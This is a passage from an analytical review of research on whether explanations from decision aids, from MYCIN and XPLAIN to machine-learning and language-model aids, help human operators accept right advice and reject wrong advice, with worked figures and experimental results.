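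Woods and colleagues report that this arrangement was "very brittle" when there were complications. Somebody has to notice when conditions are unusual, when a technician has misread an instruction or when the program contains a mistake. The program could not easily detect these problems because it depended on the technicians for its data. The technicians could have detected them more easily, but the program gave them little part in the reasoning.

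This suggests that an explanation at the end may come too late. Suppose a program prompts a technician to measure the voltage at one point, and the technician measures it at another. If the program explains that the reading will help show whether the power supply is working, the technician may notice the mistake at once. If the explanation comes only after 20 more questions, the technician has to find one bad reading in a long argument. The study therefore supports involving people throughout the diagnosis more strongly than it supports adding reasons to a finished answer.

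Research on human advisers also suggests that an aid should explain its reasoning. Alty and Coombs, whose 1980 studies Woods summarises, observed people getting help with a university's computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought about them and gave a solution with little explanation of the reasoning behind it. The solution usually worked, but often for a narrower problem than the one the person had. In the better sessions, both people helped to define the problem. Measuring an aid's accuracy would not reveal this kind of failure, because a correct answer to the wrong question would count as a success.

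Smith and Goodman (1984) tested the effect of reasons more directly, in an experiment that Woods and colleagues describe. People assembling an electrical circuit made more errors when they had only a list of steps than when they also had material relating the steps to the circuit's structure and function. This is good evidence that reasons help people carry out instructions, but weaker evidence that they help people recognise a bad instruction, which is what *h* measures.

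### What physicians asked for

Developers of medical programs had a more immediate worry, that doctors would refuse to use them. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, surveyed 146 physicians about what such a program should be able to do. Of these, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford University, and the other 61 were on the medical school's faculty or practised nearby.

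The physicians rated 15 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Some of the average ratings were as follows:

| A program should… | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
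| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Explanation had the highest rating of the 15 items, and the physicians agreed more about it than about whether a program must never be wrong. This fits the argument that an aid should explain its reasoning because it can make mistakes, since people who expect some errors have a reason to want to check the advice.

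Teach and Shortliffe concluded from their survey that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice, even a very accurate one. The survey doesn't quite show this, because the physicians rated each feature separately and never had to choose between an accurate program without explanations and a less accurate one with them. Nearly half the physicians had no experience with computers, and only 41% of those contacted outside the course returned the questionnaire. Teach and Shortliffe saw no reason to expect very different results nationally, but acknowledged they could not generalise with certainty.

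Physicians might also want explanations that don't help them, just as the helicopter pilots at Delft preferred the display with which they made the worst decisions. Teach and Shortliffe recommended that a program justify its advice in terms that are "understandable and persuasive". Persuasive explanations may get doctors to use a program, but they can lower *h* as well as *f*. Woods objected to treating acceptance as the goal for a similar reason. He thought that when users resist a machine's answers, it is very often because of a fault in how the machine and the person work together.

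### Matching trust to reliability

A better goal than persuading operators might be to give them an accurate idea of how far to trust the aid. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, traces this idea to work by Muir in 1987. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See use the terms "misuse" and "disuse", which roughly correspond to overreliance and underreliance. They also note that reliance is often a matter of degree. An operator might follow a recommendation while preparing an alternative, and the calculation above leaves out such partial reliance.

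Calibration is useful, but an operator can be perfectly calibrated about an aid's average performance and still miss all its errors. In the example, an operator who knows only that the aid is right 90% of the time, and whose own answers are right 80% of the time, should always accept the advice. Reaching 93.1% requires trusting the aid more in some cases than in others.

An explanation could help with this by showing what particular advice depends on, but it can't remove the need for trust. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance on automation when fully understanding it is impractical. A doctor who reads that a dose depends on kidney function still has to trust the formula that connects the two, or the people who tested it.

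### Could a track record be enough?

People often trust things that they can't explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, because it had worked in patients. A pilot can fly by an altimeter without understanding its mechanism, because it has been tested against a known standard. By this reasoning, an operator needs to know how often an aid is right but doesn't need to know its reasons.

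Developers may also have commercial reasons to prefer publishing a track record to explaining each answer, because an accuracy figure reveals much less about how the product works. Woods had heard some developers worry that explanations listing the rules behind each answer would help competitors copy their product.

The usual argument for explanations is that an aid's track record describes the average case, while the operator has to decide about the case at hand. Suppose an aid was right in 900 of 1,000 cases, including 855 of the 900 ordinary ones (95%) but only 45 of the 100 unusual ones (45%). An operator who knows only the overall figure will trust the aid too much in the unusual cases.

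But a more detailed record would fix this without any explanation. An operator who knew both figures could accept the advice in ordinary cases and set it aside in unusual ones. If that operator is right 80% of the time when working alone, they would make 855 + 80 = 935 right decisions, slightly more than the more selective operator in the earlier table. A designer who can provide such figures should, whether or not the aid also explains its reasoning.

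The reply is stronger where nobody has a suitable record of the aid's accuracy. No hospital is likely to know how often its aid is right on mornings when the laboratory has mixed up the samples. The record may also come from patients or equipment unlike the operator's own. Rare emergencies are a particular problem because it takes many cases to show that errors are rare. An aid that gave the right advice 300 times in a row could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nuclear plants have had far too few serious accidents to test an aid this way, and simulated accidents include only events that someone anticipated.

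In such cases the operator has to judge the reasoning itself, but can't tell from how sound it looks how often the advice is right. Babcock & Wilcox's instructors could have explained their theory of leaks clearly and sincerely, and it would still have been wrong.

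## What must an explanation contain?

A decision aid can give bad advice because it used a bad reading, applied a rule that doesn't suit the case, or never collected the fact that mattered most. An operator can catch such an error only if the explanation shows the part of the reasoning where it occurred. Developers of medical programs discovered this gradually, as doctors and students asked questions that the programs couldn't answer.

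### How MYCIN answered WHY and HOW

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to identify the bacteria behind an infection and recommend antibiotics. It contained hundreds of if–then rules based on specialists' knowledge. In plain words, rule 37 was roughly as follows:

> If the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae.

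"Gram-negative" describes how bacteria react to a laboratory stain, and the Enterobacteriaceae are the family that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold, with 1 meaning complete certainty.

MYCIN worked by backward chaining, starting from the question to be settled and working back to the facts needed to settle it. To identify an organism, it searched for rules that drew conclusions about identity. One of these, rule 3, depended on the organism's family, so finding the family became a new goal, which led to rule 37. MYCIN already had the facts for most of that rule's conditions. Another condition concerned where the patient caught the infection, and MYCIN had no rule for working that out, so it prompted the doctor for the answer.

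MYCIN recorded its goals and rules in a tree, which it used to answer questions about its reasoning. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe a doctor typing WHY in response to the question about the hospital. MYCIN replied with its current goal, finding the organism's family, and displayed rule 37, with the conditions already met listed separately from the one still open. When the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved up the tree to the next goal, identifying the organism, and to rule 3.

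HOW let the doctor move down the tree by choosing a condition from the reply and asking how MYCIN had established it. MYCIN cited rule 27 for the organism's ability to grow with or without oxygen. For the stain result, it replied "You said so" and gave the number of the question. A doctor who then learned that the laboratory had mislabelled the slide would know that the conclusion about the organism's family was unreliable.

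HOW could also reveal uncertainty that WHY left out. The reply to WHY showed rule 37's certainty factor of 0.8 but listed the oxygen condition as established, although MYCIN's certainty about that condition was also only 0.8. MYCIN multiplied a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its weakest condition, so rule 37 could support its conclusion with a certainty of at most 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, even if the doctor's own answers were all certain.

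Doctors could also ask questions in ordinary English. In one example, MYCIN explained why it had identified an organism as *E. coli* by listing the doctor's earlier estimate of 0.3 and the three rules that had raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and then 0.74, so the doctor could see that no single rule had decided the result. If the doctor asked why MYCIN had rejected a possibility, it searched for the rules that would have supported that possibility and reported why they had not applied. Rule 9, for instance, supported *Neisseria* only if the organism was round, so it could not apply to a rod.

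### What the rules left out

These answers let a doctor check whether MYCIN had followed its rules, but not whether the rules were any good. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, Clancey describes how this became obvious when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. One rule was: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule exists because this antibiotic builds up in growing bones and can permanently blacken the teeth. MYCIN did not contain that reason, so it could only repeat the rule.

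The reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. Suppose a seven-year-old has a life-threatening infection and tetracycline is the only drug at hand that would work. A doctor who knows the drug's danger is stained teeth would probably give it. If the danger were liver failure, the doctor might not. A trace of the rules would not show which danger the rule was meant to prevent.

An accurate trace could also mislead. Some rules checked that the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. MYCIN's developers assumed that children are not alcoholics, so they included the age condition to spare the doctor a pointless question, not as medical evidence. MYCIN considered alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had entered the alcoholism rule first, but a doctor might also have taken the order of the questions as a sign of medical priority.

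Clancey wrote a program that supplied some of the missing reasons for 40 rules about bacterial meningitis. It linked each rule to a stage in the process by which bacteria enter the body, travel to the site of infection, multiply and cause symptoms. Alcoholism, for example, makes it easier for bacteria from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs, and it weakens the body's defences. A doctor can check each of these claims against what they know about the patient.

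Such reasons have no natural stopping point, since a full account of the tetracycline rule soon gets into the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people once it reaches an idea they already know, and most people already know why black teeth are undesirable. The right depth therefore depends on the reader. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) described a prototype that used information about complexity and importance to fit its explanations to the user.

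A satisfying explanation can still be false. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have discredited this account, although the rule is sound and the phrase helps students remember it. By the time he wrote *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey regarded the justification of a rule as a record of why somebody wrote it. The justification helps people interpret and improve the rule, but does not prove the rule correct.

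### Recording the reasons in XPLAIN

Programmers usually know why they include each step, but they leave the reasons out of the program because it runs just as well without them. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes a way to keep those reasons. Its test case was the Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a drug that strengthens the heartbeat. Too much can cause a fatal heart rhythm, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others.

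If a doctor asked why the original version needed the blood calcium level, it replied that it was beginning therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This described the program accurately but didn't explain what calcium had to do with digitalis. Longer traces also included bookkeeping, such as adding an item to a list called "reasons of reduction", but no plain statement that the program was going to reduce the dose.

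XPLAIN was a program that wrote a new version of the advisor and recorded how it did so. It started with two collections of knowledge, one of medical facts and one of general methods. One fact was that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. One method was to look for any condition that adds to a drug's dangerous effects and lower the dose if the patient has it.

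XPLAIN searched the facts for conditions that fitted this method, found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a check for each. When a doctor asked the new advisor why it needed the potassium level, it could therefore explain how low potassium can lead to ventricular fibrillation and say that it would lower the dose to compensate. A doctor can apply the same reasoning to cases the program doesn't cover. For example, a patient with another condition that disturbs the heart's pacemaker may also need a lower dose.

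The recorded reason justified reducing the dose but not the size of the reduction. The original advisor multiplied the dose by 0.75 when calcium was too high. XPLAIN's medical facts did not include the strength of each effect, so it prompted the developer for numbers of this kind when it needed them. A doctor would still not have found out why the factor was 0.75 and not 0.6.

XPLAIN also could not help users who misunderstood its questions. In 1979 Swartout had medical students and more senior trainees use the Digitalis Advisor and ask him any questions they had. One was unsure how to answer when the program asked whether kidney function was stable, because the patient's kidneys were working badly but not getting worse. In the program, "stable" meant "not changing". A doctor who took it to mean "normal" would have entered the wrong answer, and every later step would have followed correctly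 from that answer. Explanations therefore sometimes need to define terms.

### Plans, reasons and predictions

MYCIN and the Digitalis Advisor mostly explained how they reached a conclusion. An operator supervising a robot or a drone also needs to know what the machine is about to do and the likely result. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), written for the US Army Research Laboratory, sorts this information into three levels. Its model adapts a theory of situation awareness in which a person perceives what is there, understands what it means and predicts what will happen next.

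Suppose that software proposes sending one of two unmanned vehicles to inspect a target:

| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The aid's current state, goal and plan | Vehicle B will go to the target by the northern route. |
| 2 | The reasoning and constraints behind the plan | Vehicle A is closer but doesn't have the right camera. |
| 3 | The predicted result and its uncertainty | Vehicle B should arrive in 12 to 18 minutes, but the weather report is six hours old. |

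The second level stops the operator from wrongly changing the plan to send the closer vehicle. When an operator sees the weather change, the third level lets them realise that the predicted arrival time may be wrong. Chen and colleagues don't require all three levels every time, because an operator in a hurry might need only the plan and its likely result.

The model is useful as a checklist, but it doesn't specify how deep an explanation should go. Both MYCIN's rule about tetracycline and the full account of how the drug damages teeth would count as reasoning at the second level. A designer could therefore satisfy the model with the rule alone and leave out the underlying account, which Clancey found missing.

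Uncertainty is hard to convey because people misread probabilities. An increase in the success rate from 95% to 99% looks small, but it cuts failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100. Chen and colleagues suggest using ranges and graphics instead of single numbers. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, since people take bigger risks when the same odds are presented as losses. However, people tend to be too cautious when they see only the chance of success, so giving both figures, such as "95 succeed and 5 fail", would be more neutral.

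### What machine-learning aids can show

XPLAIN could record its reasons because people had first written down the medical facts and methods. A machine-learning aid finds patterns in past cases, so it usually has no written reasons to record. Designers have developed other kinds of explanation for these aids, and each answers a different question.

Suppose a man in his seventies is in intensive care with sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors have given him a lot of fluid to raise his blood pressure. He now needs more and more oxygen, perhaps because fluid is collecting in his lungs. A decision-support system recommends a diuretic, a drug that removes fluid. The case resembles one in a recent study, but the explanations below are invented.

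| Type of explanation | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Which inputs affected the prediction, and by how much? | His risk of needing a ventilator is 60%, compared with an average of 20%. Fluid gain adds 20 points and oxygen need adds 20. |
| Similar cases | What happened to patients like this one? | Of 100 similar patients, 40 received a diuretic and 30 of them survived. Of the other 60, 36 survived. |
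| Contrast | Why this and not the alternative? | A diuretic and not more fluid, because his oxygen need rose after each of the last two doses of fluid. |
| Confidence | How likely is the advice to be right? | 70% |
| Source | Where can the doctor check this claim? | This morning's chest X-ray report |
| Written rationale | How does the argument fit together? | He has gained 6 litres in two days and his breathing is getting worse, so removing fluid should help. |

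Feature attribution produces precise-looking numbers that are easy to misread. One common method, Shapley values, adds the inputs one at a time in every possible order and averages the difference each one makes to the prediction. Suppose the aid would predict a risk of 20% without the fluid gain or the oxygen need, 30% with either one alone, and 60% with both. The fluid gain adds 10 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 20 points. A doctor who discovered the fluid figure was wrong might expect the predicted risk to fall by 20 points, to 40%, but without that figure the aid would predict 30%.

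A counterfactual, a kind of contrast, gives that answer directly by stating what the aid would have predicted if an input had been different. But it describes the model, not the patient, so removing the fluid would not necessarily halve the man's risk. Neither explanation gives a medical reason, so Clancey's objection to MYCIN's rules applies to both. A doctor with only the attribution is in some ways worse off than a user of MYCIN, who could at least read the rule.

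Similar cases let a doctor compare the advice with experience, if the comparison is fair. In the example, 75% of the patients who received a diuretic survived, compared with 60% of the others. Diuretics may have helped, or doctors may tend to give them to patients who are already recovering. The doctor can't tell which from the survival figures alone, and needs to know how the two groups differed before treatment.

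A confidence figure is useful only if it matches the aid's record. About 70% of the recommendations marked 70% should turn out to be right. Even then, the figure is only an average over earlier cases.

Aids that use language models can also cite sources and write their own rationales. A source gives the doctor something outside the aid to check, but the doctor has to open it to see whether it supports the claim, applies to this patient and is up to date. A rationale shows how the facts are supposed to lead to the advice. The doctor can check those facts, but even if they are all true, the aid may have reached its advice in some other way.

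In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how several kinds of information affected doctors' thinking about sepsis. Their decision aid compared each patient with the 100 most similar patients in a large set of hospital records. Twenty-five doctors in specialist training thought aloud while planning treatment for four complex cases, three with different versions of the aid and one without it.

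A list of the ways in which a patient was typical of similar patients had no visible influence on any doctor, but a list of unusual features did. For one woman, the second list included a history of heart-valve disease, a reason to limit fluids, but her latest heart scan showed no such disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the list looked for further evidence and decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without an aid gave her more than a litre. The list of unusual features seems to have helped by pointing to a conflict for the doctors to resolve, since they decided the opposite of what the feature itself suggested.

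Mentioning a treatment also had an effect. In the case that resembles the example above, 12 of the 19 doctors whose display mentioned diuretics considered giving them, compared with one of the six who had no aid. An explanation that lists alternatives can therefore change a decision before the doctor has read any reasons. The study had only five or six doctors for each combination of case and display. It shows how the information influenced doctors but not whether they made better decisions, because often nobody knows the best treatment for such patients.

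### Counter-evidence, missing data and limits

All six explanations in the table support the recommendation, but a doctor deciding whether to accept it also needs to know what counts against it. For the man with sepsis, the aid could add that he still depends on two drugs to keep his blood pressure up and that removing fluid might lower it. The Navy's "basis for assessment" panel did something similar for threats. The woman's heart scan suggests that doctors look harder when the evidence conflicts.

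Missing inputs are harder to notice, because a feature attribution divides the prediction only among the inputs the aid has. If the aid has no access to X-rays, the attribution will leave them out rather than give them a score of zero. MYCIN let doctors ask why it had not found out about something. Chen and colleagues describe a robot for infantry squads that would notify soldiers if it lacked information it needed, such as where it could take cover from enemy fire. An aid can also give the time and origin of each input, which would help a doctor who knows that the laboratory mixed up that morning's samples.

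An operator also needs to know when a case is outside the aid's competence. This is easy if the designer knows the limit in advance. Swartout's example is a program for adults that displays a message if someone tries to use it for an infant. A good justification can also reveal limits the designer didn't foresee. If it includes the assumption that the patient's kidneys clear a drug at the normal rate, a doctor whose patient is on dialysis can see that the advice doesn't apply.

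Machine-learning aids need some other test, such as whether they have seen enough similar cases. The aid that Sivaraman and colleagues built gave no recommendation about a treatment if fewer than 10 of the 100 similar patients had received it. One doctor complained that this display could have been the most useful but never really provided an answer. Even without a recommendation, doctors could learn that few comparable patients had received the treatment. But a search for the 100 most similar patients will always find 100, even if none of them is much like the current patient. The doctor also needs to know how similar they are to judge whether the comparison is meaningful.

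## Do explanations help people tell good advice from bad?

An explanation that contains everything an operator needs may still not improve the decision, because the operator may not read it or may assume the advice is sound just because it comes with reasons. Researchers have run experiments on the effects of explanations since the early 2000s, and the results depend on which of three outcomes they measured: whether people like or trust the aid more, make more right decisions on average, or follow right advice and reject wrong advice.

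Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls an explanation "plausible" if people find it coherent and understandable, and uses "utility" for whether it helps them achieve their goal. An explanation can easily be plausible without having utility.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

In a typical experiment, an aid recommends one of two options, and the researchers make the aid wrong on a fixed share of trials. The hit rate is the proportion of correct advice that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the proportion of wrong advice that they reject. The table below uses invented figures for an aid that is right 80% of the time.

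| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Agreement with the aid | Right decisions | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 88% | 70% | 76.4% | 84.4% | 1.70 | −0.33 |
| Explanation that only persuades | 92% | 62% | 81.2% | 86.0% | 1.71 | −0.55 |
| Explanation that confirms right advice | 92% | 70% | 79.6% | 87.6% | 1.93 | −0.44 |
| Explanation that exposes wrong advice | 88% | 86% | 73.2% | 87.6% | 2.26 | −0.05 |

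The second row describes people who are more likely to agree with advice after seeing an explanation, but no better at telling right advice from wrong. They still make more right decisions than people without an explanation, because most of the advice is right. Out of 100 decisions, they reject right advice about three fewer times and accept wrong advice between one and two more times. If accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice, the explanation increases total harm, even though agreement and average accuracy both rise.

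The last two rows have the same accuracy, but only the explanation in the last row would help a naval officer worried about firing on an airliner. That explanation also produces the least agreement with the aid.

The last two columns come from signal detection theory. If *H* is the hit rate, *F* is the proportion of wrong advice that people accept, and *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, then

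*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

*d′* measures how well people discriminate between right and wrong advice, and a more negative *c* means a stronger tendency to agree. Persuasion alone changes *c* but not *d′*. However, *d′* also rises in the third row, where people reject wrong advice no more often than before. A study that reports better discrimination may therefore not have found that people reject more wrong advice, so studies need to report the correct rejection rate separately.

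A hit rate is also limited because someone who accepts right advice might have reached the same answer alone. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments with AI aids, describes two measures that avoid this problem. Both require people to answer before they see the advice. Relative AI reliance is the proportion of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the person switched. Relative self-reliance is the proportion of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the person kept their answer.

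Suppose someone disagrees with the aid in 25 of 100 cases. The aid is right in 15 of these, and the person switches to its answer in 9 of them, so relative AI reliance is 60%. The person is right in the other 10 and keeps their own answer in 7, so relative self-reliance is 70%. These measures leave out the 75 cases in which the person and the aid agreed from the start, because those cases give no information about reliance.

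The drawback of these measures is that answering before seeing the advice changes how people treat it. Researchers have tested answering first as a remedy for overreliance, so an experiment that uses these measures may find less overreliance than there is in a hospital or control room, where the advice is usually on the screen from the beginning. People answered first in 20 of the 22 experiments.

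### Experiments with operators' aids

In an early study, *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide, with an aid's help, whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it did not deserve it.

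The explanation concerned the aid in general, not any particular slide, so the students could not have used it to identify wrong answers. But it could make an error look understandable instead of alarming. This helps people who rely too little on a good aid, but it also encourages overreliance on a bad one. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, found a similar effect in a simplified ship-collision task. When people were told in advance which facts the aid used, they complied with it more and performed better.

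In later studies, the aid explained each recommendation. Many of these studies used the three-level model of transparency described earlier, in which the aid shows its plan, then its reasoning, then its predictions and their uncertainty. In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), people directed several unmanned vehicles with an aid that recommended a main plan and a backup. Performance, trust and perceived usability rose with each level of transparency, but workload and response time did not. Earlier research had found that working with a more transparent aid took more time and effort.

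In that experiment, the aid was wrong on three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information that the participants had, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Explanations should help most in this situation. The experiment is less suited to testing whether people can find a mistake in the aid's reasoning.

Showing uncertainty may limit trust. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust increased with transparency but stopped increasing once the display also showed uncertainty.

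A review by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, part of van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, covers 17 controlled experiments. People who were responding to an aid's proposals or supervising it tended to understand the situation better and perform better when the aid was more transparent, without any added workload, though the results varied with the task and the type of aid. "Performance" in such a review combines average accuracy with other outcomes, so the trend doesn't show that people rejected more wrong advice.

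### Right advice accepted, wrong advice still accepted

Tatasciore, Loft and colleagues in Australia have tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad in a series of experiments. Students choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel and how easily others can detect it, and conditions such as rain change the scores. An aid recommends one vehicle. One display shows how much weight the aid gives each score. A fuller one adds bar graphs of the adjusted scores, with a symbol for every condition the aid took into account.

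When the aid is wrong, it has left out a condition or miscalculated its effect, and the fuller display shows the error. If it left out rain, for example, the rain symbol appears on the map but not on the graph, so a student can find the mistake by comparing the two.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students completed 200 missions each with an aid that was right 75% of the time. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025) reports two further experiments, with 73 and 88 students and an aid that was right 80% of the time, and a pooled analysis of six of the group's experiments. The fuller display had these effects compared with the plainer one:

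| Outcome | 2024 | 2025, first experiment | 2025, second experiment | Six experiments pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | More | More | More | More |
| Wrong advice rejected | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Discrimination (*d′*) | Better | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better |
| Time for right decisions | Shorter | No clear difference | Shorter | Shorter |
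| Perceived workload | Lower | Not measured separately | No clear difference | Lower |

The second row shows that students rejected no more wrong advice with the fuller display than without it, even though the display contained the evidence of every error.

It is harder to tell whether they were simply persuaded. In the first experiment of 2025, the hit rate rose from 88% to 92%, the correct rejection rate fell slightly, *d′* didn't change and *c* moved from −0.30 to −0.48. That looks much like the persuasive explanation in the invented table. The 2024 results look more like the third row, where an explanation confirms right advice. If students had only become more agreeable, they should have accepted more wrong advice too, and there was no sign that they did.

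Practice may account for part of the difference. In the second experiment of 2025, students who began with the fuller display did no better than those who began with the plainer one. In the last of three blocks, however, students using the fuller display were clearly better at telling good advice from bad than those using the plainer one. In the first experiment, the display changed from one mission to the next, which might have kept people from developing a method for reading the graphs.

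Other results are less favourable. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021) in which transparency made people less likely to reject wrong advice and worse overall at telling good advice from bad. In another study it cites, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people beforehand how reliable the aid was. Transparency helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but not from the more reliable one.

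### Warnings and confidence figures

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the same kind of mission to test whether telling people when to look closely at an explanation helps. Students got a message to slow down and check the display carefully when their trust seemed out of line with the aid's reliability. The messages did not make decisions more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display.

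The 2024 experiment tested a different cue. For half the students, the aid displayed "highly confident" or "somewhat confident" on each mission, which they knew meant 90% and 60%. Students clearly used the labels. On less confident missions, they rejected more wrong advice but also more right advice, took longer and found the work harder. They were no better at telling right advice from wrong, and overall they did no better than students without the labels. They also made no better use of the bar graphs when the aid's confidence was low.

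Pilots had benefited from a confidence display in an earlier icing experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), which the 2024 study discusses. The results probably differ because low confidence meant different things in the two experiments. The pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so always rejecting that advice, as some pilots did, would usually be correct. The students' low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time, so a student who rejected all of it would be wrong on 60% of those missions. The label therefore helps only someone who then finds out which of the recommendations are bad.

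### AI explanations before 2025

Researchers began with higher hopes for AI aids, because a person and a machine that make different mistakes could in principle do better together than either alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested this with an AI about as accurate as the participants. In two tasks, people judged whether a review was positive, and in a third they answered questions from a law-school admission test. People with the AI did better than people or AI alone, but explanations did not add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

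Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, instead changed how people received the advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredients to replace in a meal, with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some saw its recommendation and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These "cognitive forcing" designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations but did not eliminate it. The designs that reduced overreliance the most received the worst ratings. People who said they enjoyed demanding thought benefited more than others.

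In five experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations made little difference to overreliance on easy mazes, but on hard ones, which took a lot of effort to solve alone, an explanation that was easy to follow reduced it. A larger reward for accuracy also reduced overreliance.

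The largest test with professionals from this period was less encouraging. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, had 457 clinicians diagnose the cause of breathing failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. The study then gave them predictions from a standard model or from one with a deliberate bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in older patients. Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Their accuracy changed as follows:

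| Prediction | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps for the biased model highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, so in principle they could have revealed the bias. Biased predictions had lowered accuracy by about eleven points, and adding the heat maps recovered only about two of them. Even this gain could have been due to chance, since the margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The result rules out a full recovery but not a modest benefit.

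The 2026 sepsis study described earlier doesn't settle the question, because it could not show whether the doctors' decisions improved.

### Explanations written by a language model

Language models can write an explanation in fluent prose, which might make a wrong answer more convincing than a heat map could. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 paid participants who had no special expertise. Each judged an AI's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Half the verdicts were wrong. The screen showed whether the AI had rated the claim true or false and how certain it was, as a percentage. Participants could also click to open two documents the AI had used.

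One group had no further explanation, a second read the AI's reasons for its verdict, and a third read its reasons for being more or less certain, such as a contradiction between the two documents. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 73% | 76% | 71% |
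| Used wrong verdicts | 36% | 39% | 32% |
| Opened every document | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Rated helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.8 |

People rated both kinds of written explanation as more helpful, but they were no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones with either kind. The difference between the first two rows is 37 percentage points in two groups and 39 in the third, and no difference between groups in how they used the verdicts was statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the ratings would have recommended the explanations, even though they had no measurable effect on reliance.

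People who were given an explanation were much less likely to open every document, and apparently treated the explanation as a substitute for reading them. This did them no harm here, but if an explanation had misreported a document, fewer people could have noticed. People who trusted the AI more also used the documents less, so the people most likely to believe a wrong explanation may also be the least likely to check it.

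Warren and colleagues argue that access to the evidence let people evaluate the AI whatever explanation they had, and that written explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is available. The experiment cannot establish the first claim because every group had the documents, so there is no comparison with people who lacked them. The second claim fits their figures, though 208 people are enough to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one.

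The answer options also limit the comparison with other studies. Choosing "Do more research" is not the same as rejecting the verdict, and it carried no penalty for participants. It was hardly a mistake to choose it when the AI's verdict was right but the AI was only 31% certain. An officer facing an approaching aircraft can't keep doing research indefinitely.

Even so, 205 of the 208 participants opened at least one document. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, between 10% and 28% of people clicked on the links in an AI's answers. Putting the document on the same screen seems to make a large difference, although the experiment's instructions and narrow task probably also raised the rate.

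### Persuasion

The simplest account is that explanations persuade people even when the reasons are poor. An aid that gives reasons looks competent, and people accept its advice because of that. If so, explanations should increase acceptance of both right and wrong advice.

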